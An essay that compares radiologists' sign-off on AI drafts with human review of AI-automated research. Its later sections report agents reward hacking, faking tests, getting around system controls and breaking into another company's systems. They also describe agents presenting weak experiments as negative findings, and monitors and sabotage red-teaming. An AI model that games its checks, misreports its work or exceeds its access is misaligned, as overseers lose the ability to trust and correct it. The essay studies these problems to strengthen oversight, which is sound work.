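Hinton's point about elastic demand has a precedent in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. A study that Mousa cites found that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Hospitals did not lay off radiologists, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient who had left the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors also began to order scans that had once been too slow to be useful, such as whole-body CT after an accident.

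Hinton explains the mechanism by cost, but that part of his argument is weak for Medicare patients because Medicare's fee for a reading does not automatically fall when software makes the reading quicker. Waiting time does fall, and shorter waits seem to have mattered more than price in the digital transition.

It isn't clear how much of the recent growth is due to AI. Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance, and both would raise demand even without AI. Case loads also rose for several years before drafting software was in common use. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing imaging volumes at hospitals that adopted time-saving software with those at similar hospitals that did not, and no study appears to have done this.

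AI can also increase radiologists' work directly, by finding things they then have to check. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (2021) reviewed recent imaging research and judged that more than 86% of the AI studies would add to radiologists' workload if hospitals applied them. This judgement was based on published research rather than measurements in hospitals, but it was a better guide to the next five years than Hinton's forecast.

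### Rules that keep a physician in the job

American rules on signing, payment and insurance discourage hospitals from using software alone, even where it might be accurate enough. But payment rules can't be the only thing that has kept radiologists in work. An NHS hospital would not lose a physician's fee by automating some reading, yet Britain is short of radiologists, by 30% according to a professional census cited in Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*.

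Timing also suggests that the rules are not the whole explanation, since most of the relevant American ones are older than Hinton's forecast. They might stop a hospital from cutting radiologists but would not make it hire more. The most plausible cause of the higher pay and unfilled posts is that imaging has grown faster than the supply of people trained to read it.

Each explanation probably applies to different images. The software's limits are enough to explain why radiologists still read most CT and MRI scans, while for mammograms and normal chest X-rays the rules now look like the larger obstacle. A state or country could test whether they are by letting software clear one type of image without a radiologist. If hospitals there kept paying radiologists to read those images, the rules would not have been the main obstacle.

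### Mitchell Katz's proposal

Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, wants to run something close to that test. On March 25, 2026, he told a panel organised by Crain's New York Business that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulations. Under his proposal, AI would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*.

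Two other hospital executives on the panel supported the idea. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called it a potential game-changer. David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that when its software reports no cancer in a woman who is not at high risk, the result is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

That figure can't be relied on without knowing which cancers it counts. In MASAI, about 18 in every 10,000 women whose mammograms got the usual reading by two radiologists were diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening. Some of those cancers were probably too small to see at screening or had grown since. Lubarsky's figure is much lower, so it probably leaves out most cancers found later.

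Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any use of AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He has a strong case for scans that can show many diseases, but his claim goes beyond the evidence for screening mammograms. In the PRAIM study, radiologists found very few cancers in the examinations that the software had classified as normal. Doctors Council (2026), the union for physicians in Katz's hospitals, asked the hospitals' managers to "value healers over algorithms" but offered no evidence on accuracy.

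Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. He told a conference in April that radiologists cost the county less than 1% of a $9.2 billion budget, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports. Replacing them all would save less than $92 million, or under 8% of the $1.2 billion annual shortfall the system expects within four years. Katz's plan would save even less, because it keeps radiologists for abnormal images and for every other kind of scan. The plan could still be worthwhile if it let more women have mammograms, another reason Katz gives for it.

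A change in New York's rules would not be enough for mammograms in any case, because federal rules also require an interpreting physician.

### A forecast of 33% fewer hours

Langlotz made the most detailed forecast of how AI will affect radiologists' workload. He listed the tasks that fill a radiologist's day, estimated how much each kind of software would shorten each task over five years, and combined the effects. He predicted a 33% reduction in hours, with a range of 14% to 49%.

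For X-rays, for example, Langlotz assumes that software will handle 40% of them with no human reader, and that drafting software will shorten the reading of the rest by 20%. Of every 100 hours radiologists now spend on X-rays, 60 would remain after the first change and 48 after the second. Smaller effects, such as the extra work when software finds something unexpected, then raise or lower the total.

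Langlotz acknowledges that many of these inputs are his own judgement. He had published evidence of a 15% gain from drafting on X-rays, but assumed a larger gain across all types of scan because he expects CT and MRI to benefit more. Drafting alone would save about 13% of total hours, since studies take up two-thirds of the day and drafting shortens that time by a fifth. Much of the remaining forecast saving would come from images that no radiologist reads, which American rules do not currently allow. Langlotz calls his estimates the upper end of what is likely, because not every hospital will buy every product.

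He concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in imaging will probably more than offset the saving, but he did not model that growth. The table shows how much growth would be needed. The last column assumes growth of 5% a year, about the rate one remote-reading company gives for American imaging.

| Fall in hours for the same workload | Annual growth in imaging that would offset it | Total hours after five years at 5% growth |
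|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.1% | 10% more |
| 33% | 8.3% | 14% fewer |
| 49% | 14.4% | 35% fewer |

On his central estimate, imaging would have to grow by more than 8% a year to keep radiologists as busy as they are now. He says CT, MRI and similar scans have nearly doubled in a decade, which is about 7% a year, and other imaging has probably grown more slowly. It is still reasonable to conclude that radiologists will keep their jobs, but mainly because the saving will probably be less than 33% and because radiologists are already in short supply. With thousands of vacancies, the profession could lose several per cent of its hours before anyone became unemployed.

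### Three versions of the job in 2035

Beger and colleagues disagree about what comes next, so each of the three wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035 without consulting the others.

Amine Korchi, a radiologist, expects the profession to grow because AI will make imaging more useful and so increase demand. Jan Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with harder and better jobs, because each one will produce more. Christoph Agten, also a radiologist, expects the profession to split into three groups. A few specialists would handle the hardest cases and supervise the AI, and a second group would do hands-on procedures. A large remote workforce would approve AI reports at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay.

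Agten's last group would have the weakest form of sign-off. Its members would read almost nothing without AI, see few errors, and have strong reasons to work fast. Earlier experiments found that readers tend to miss the software's mistakes under these conditions. The group's members would still be legally responsible. The paper concedes that this version has the least direct evidence, because no health system uses autonomous reporting on that scale.

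The EU's AI Act requires only general oversight, so it offers less protection against this than some people who discussed the job descriptions online assumed. They thought the Act would prevent it by requiring a radiologist to sign.

In all three versions, a radiologist still answers for the AI's results. This agreement is weak evidence that the role will survive, because there are only three writers and two of them are radiologists. Beger's employer sells imaging AI, and Korchi holds shares in or advises many companies in the field. Agten declares no conflicts.

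### Was the forecast wrong or early?

Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed for Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), thinks the technology will eventually succeed, but that medical AI is closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026. He compares it to the first self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. Hinton now describes his forecast as "way early".

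His claim about reading images can fairly be called early. The 2019 program in the chest X-ray experiment outperformed most of the radiologists. That was within his five years, but it covered only one part of the job. By 2026, when his ten years ran out, software had not clearly overtaken radiologists across everything they might find on a scan.

The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. If American hospitals had followed it from 2017, they would have lost about 1,100 trainees a year. Training takes at least five years, so by the summer of 2026 the country would be missing five classes, or about 5,500 radiologists, on top of the more than 7,000 openings it already had. Doctors who began training in 2017 despite Hinton's advice have been working since about 2022, and their pay is still rising. Even if AI takes over most reading in 2035, they will have had more than a decade of work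 that patients needed.

Gans thinks that because radiologists had seemed unusually exposed to AI, their survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers in other jobs. That inference depends on why radiologists kept their jobs. If growing demand for imaging kept them busy, workers in other occupations with growing demand might fare as well. But if signature and payment rules protected them, their experience is weak evidence about jobs without such rules.

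Hinton's long-term forecast is now hard to test because he no longer attaches a date to it. The evidence for it would be stronger if hospitals chose to leave radiology posts empty and radiologists' pay fell while the number of scans kept growing. A shrinking workforce alone would not be enough, since radiologists might retire faster than hospitals could train new ones.

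## How far does the radiology model fit human sign-off on automated AI research?

AI companies also have people approve work that software has drafted, although no rules like radiology's on signatures, payment and insurance require them to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. But the researcher who approves AI's work has less independent evidence than a radiologist and far more output to read.

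### What people approve

Suppose an AI agent, software that carries out a task over many steps, is testing a new filter for the text a company uses to train its models. The agent writes the filter, trains one small model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and reports that the filter raised the score on a coding test from 61% to 64%. A researcher reads the report, approves the code and recommends the filter for the next large model. But the model trained on filtered text did better because the filter favoured web pages containing the test's questions and answers, which neither the report nor the researcher mentions.

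The researcher has approved a piece of code and a result. People at AI companies also approve papers and decide when to train or release a model.

| What a person approves | What happens next | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| A code change | The company merges it into code that others build on | A crash, a failed test or a later bug report |
| An experiment's result | Colleagues build on the idea or drop it | Someone repeats the experiment with better data |
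| A paper | A journal or conference publishes it | Other researchers fail to reproduce it |
| Training or releasing a model | The company spends the money, or the public gets the model | The model misbehaves in tests or in use |

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition does not require the person to understand the output. The figure is only a rough guide, because Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate the work. Anthropic says none of the work it measured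 was fully autonomous.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Agents carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who intervenes is following the task, but may step in because a result looks wrong without reading the code behind it.

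Software also does much of the checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. One program checks every action before an agent takes it, and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people. In radiology, by contrast, the FDA does not let triage software remove a scan from a radiologist's queue.

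### Evidence that the AI produced itself

A radiologist who doubts a draft report can look at the X-ray, which came from a scanner, not the drafting software. In the filter example, the agent wrote the code, ran the training and drew the chart. The researcher could examine the training text, but it might run to billions of words, and the obvious way to search it is to ask another agent.

Some AI researchers say they already see their work largely through the models that a human signer would be checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the practice is.

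Research does have one advantage over radiology, because someone can rerun an experiment. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had nearly mastered the benchmark that measures this. Rerunning an experiment would expose an invented number or a lucky result but not the flaw in the filter, because the leaked answers would still be in the training text and the score would again be about 64%.

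An agent may also have learned to satisfy its checkers. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as passing an automatic test. If the test is incomplete, a model can earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Bodkin and colleagues cite studies that documented agents leaving work unfinished, faking tests and getting around system controls. Radiology software, by contrast, learns mostly from labelled images, and its training does not usually reward it when a radiologist accepts a mark.

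A radiologist who corrects 40% of a program's ordinary mistakes will probably correct a similar share next month. But if a research agent's training has removed the mistakes that reviewers notice, the remaining ones will be harder to find, and a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes will overstate how many of them a signer will catch.

### Errors that nobody discovers

A missed cancer usually grows until someone finds it. The company in the example might learn about the filter if its large model did badly on new coding questions, but a large training run combines many changes, and the score would not show which one caused the problem. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws that reach a trained model may be undetectable, and that fixing them requires retraining.

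False negative results are even harder to discover. Suppose an agent tests a good idea badly and reports that it has no effect, and the team drops it. This is like giving the all-clear on a scan that shows a tumour, except that no patient falls ill and returns. The team would find out only if someone else later tried the idea and succeeded.

Research also lacks a standard unit of work. A chest X-ray is much the same in any hospital, so researchers can count errors per 1,000 X-rays and Medicare can set a fee for each X-ray. Bodkin and colleagues propose reviewing "contributions", which they define by purpose and effect. One contribution might be a new dataset and another an experiment involving hundreds of agents at once, so two companies that each reported an error rate of 3% per contribution might be measuring quite different things.

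The AI tools also change quickly, without the FDA review that a substantial change to radiology software needs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where three new versions of Claude arrived between September 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers could not separate the versions' effects. A reviewer who had learned where one version tended to fail might have had only a few months to use that knowledge.

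### Who insists on a careful approval

Nobody needs a licence to approve a training run. If the filter turns out to be flawed, the researcher may be embarrassed, but no patient can sue and no malpractice insurer will ask what the researcher checked. No Medicare rule makes payment depend on a human reading, and the company pays the researcher's salary either way.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover much automated AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent incidents of this kind involved models the public could not use. OpenAI responded by shutting down part of its training infrastructure and pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks, which shows that its managers had the authority to stop work.

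Stopping one project can have less effect than it seems. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, its reinforcement-learning teams used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of that reduction, OpenAI reports. A radiologist who refuses to sign a report stops that report, while a research manager who withholds approval from one model may mostly redirect the work to others.

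Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. The plan is voluntary, and access alone would not give the evaluators the power to stop anything.

### What happened to review when output doubled

The best evidence on how people review AI's work under pressure comes from ordinary software development. He and colleagues studied a company that sells customer-support software, not an AI laboratory. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it is merged.

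The company reached its target ten months later. Of the 802 developers in the data, 564 had at least three active months, and their average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total volume was 3.1 times the earlier level, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing.

The table applies the study's percentages to an imaginary team that began with 100 pull requests a month and ten reviewers.

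| Each month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Each reviewer commented on about four pull requests a month in both periods. Most of the extra pull requests were either approved without a comment or not reviewed by a person, and approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer. To comment on 39% of pull requests again, the team would have needed about 28 reviewers instead of 15. Those reviewers would also have had more to read, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

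A reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without a comment because the code is good. The quality measures also held up fairly well. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out hidden harms. Someone has to notice an error before they can undo a change, just as they do before adding an addendum to a radiology report. The figures are also consistent with a less worrying explanation, which is that human reviewers had never caught many serious defects and the company lost little by reviewing less.

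Reviewers who looked at AI's code did not simply approve it. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those attributed to AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. In public projects, too, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments than people's, although projects merged agents' work faster on average.

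Review is less thorough in other public projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and AI together closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The equivalent in a hospital would be checking a new resident's drafts less carefully than a consultant's.

AI companies appear to face the same shortage of reviewers. Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

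### Two studies that their reviewers rejected

Reviewing code does not show whether the research behind it is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used questions supplied by two research teams from papers they had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to tell when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing power to answer each question. The teams then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

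They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but they tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, gave them up early and presented the failures as findings. In the study on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". This kind of false negative could close off a line of research.

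The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

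Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking and found no significant case. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims rather than fake evidence for them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

The original authors were close to ideal signers. They had spent months on the question and reached their own answer before they saw the agent's, like a radiologist who reads the X-ray before the draft. Few people who approve an agent's work will have done that, because people delegate a study to avoid doing it themselves. The agent's papers were also plainly poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same experts would have caught a subtle flaw in a well-written paper. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods.

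### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a person can sometimes approve a result without reading all the work behind it. A researcher or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions no matter who wrote the proof, so an AI that had learned to sound convincing would have no advantage.

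The signer still has to check that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means. Suppose an agent claims to have proved that a new method never takes more steps than an old one, and states this as "old steps minus new steps is at least zero". When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it rounds negative answers up to zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. The statement would be true even if the new method took many more steps. A careful signer would read the statement and every definition in it, and ask Lean to list any assumptions the proof relies on.

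Most AI research can't use this method because its claims are about what happens when someone trains a model. No proof can show that the filter produces a better model. A programmer could prove that the filter removes every exact copy of a test question, which would have prevented part of the leak, but the filter would still let through reworded questions.

A valid proof may also leave people unsure what the result means. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, commented in his newsletter on a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the power of quantum computers. He wrote of mostly automated researchers producing results that people then need to understand.

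### Why journals don't accept AI as an author

After several papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said in 2023 that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Many journals follow the committee's recommendations, which require an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. AI can arguably do the first two, but a journal that suspects a figure is false cannot usefully hold a program to account.

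The committee doesn't expect each author to have checked everything. Authors should know which co-author is responsible for each of the other parts, so on a paper with ten authors, each can understand just a tenth of the work. If an agent ran the experiments, one of the human authors would have to answer for them.

These authorship rules make someone answerable for a paper, but a journal can't easily tell whether that person examined the data. Peer review is also a weak safeguard. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The authorship rules also don't cover most of what an AI company's researchers approve, since a data filter or a training recipe may never appear in a paper.

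### Is radiology a good guide to other jobs?

Radiology could easily mislead people about how long sign-off will last elsewhere. American hospitals can't simply drop the physician's signature, but a software company studied by He and colleagues needed no one's permission to let the share of pull requests with any human review fall from 89% to 68% in about a year. Radiologists have also had more and more scans to read, whereas a company could meet growing demand for code with more agents.

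A radiologist who approves a wrong draft usually harms one patient, but someone who approves a flawed filter for training text affects every model trained on that text and everyone who uses those models. Radiology also has no experience with software that may have learned in training to get past the person checking it.

Radiology has better evidence than AI research on how experts behave when they check software. The breast-screening readers in the English experiment were trained specialists with a readable image and a clear question, and they still missed cancers that the program missed. There is no obvious reason to expect researchers who approve thousands of lines of code on a deadline to do better.

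AI companies could apply some of radiology's lessons more easily than hospitals can. A hospital that plants a false report has to keep it out of a patient's record, while a company can plant a bug in a copy of its code. The company can also undo a merged change in minutes and compare reviewers' judgements of the same work without exposing anyone to radiation. Radiology is therefore a fairly good guide to the problems AI companies will have if they keep human reviewers, but a poor guide to whether they will keep them.

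### What a research signature would need

For its researchers' signatures to mean something, a company would first have to give them evidence that the agent could not alter. For the filter, a separate team could keep a set of coding questions that no agent had seen and score both small models on it. If the filter's advantage disappeared, the researcher would know that the 64% was false without reading the training text.

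The researcher would also have to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this through comprehension audits, which resemble a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors choose a contribution, study it and question the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. Each important part must be understood by at least one of them. If they fail, they must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

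The contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because often nobody can. Such an audit could miss the filter's flaw. A researcher might explain every line of the filter and still not know that the test answers had leaked, because the mistake was in what the score meant.

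Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make researchers check more carefully even when nobody audits them. They cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The experiment gives some support to the safeguard that Dratsch suggested for radiologists but did not test. The result may not carry over to a signer who is penalized for delaying but not for approving.

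An audit of reviewers' understanding would therefore also need a test of how many errors they catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage. As described, the exercise mainly tests automated monitors. A company could extend it by planting subtle flaws, such as leaked test data, in work sent to human reviewers and publishing the share they caught.

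Reviewers would also need a manageable workload. The 15 reviewers in the capacity example could comment on about 65 pull requests a month, so the company would have to decide which 65 of the 310 most needed human review. It could label the others as checked by software only. A vice-president deciding whether to release a model would then know how much of its code no person had read, which would be unclear if all 310 were simply marked as approved.

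Finally, someone outside the company would have to care whether the signature was honest. Other professions have arrangements like this. Nuclear operators need a licence, and chief executives of American public companies must personally certify their financial statements. Bodkin and colleagues caution that such regimes cover systems whose principles people understand well, unlike modern AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers whether management processes exist, not what staff understand. Embedded evaluators could run the audits, provided the company could not dismiss them for failing a team. Otherwise, a company losing a race to release its next model could lower the pass mark.
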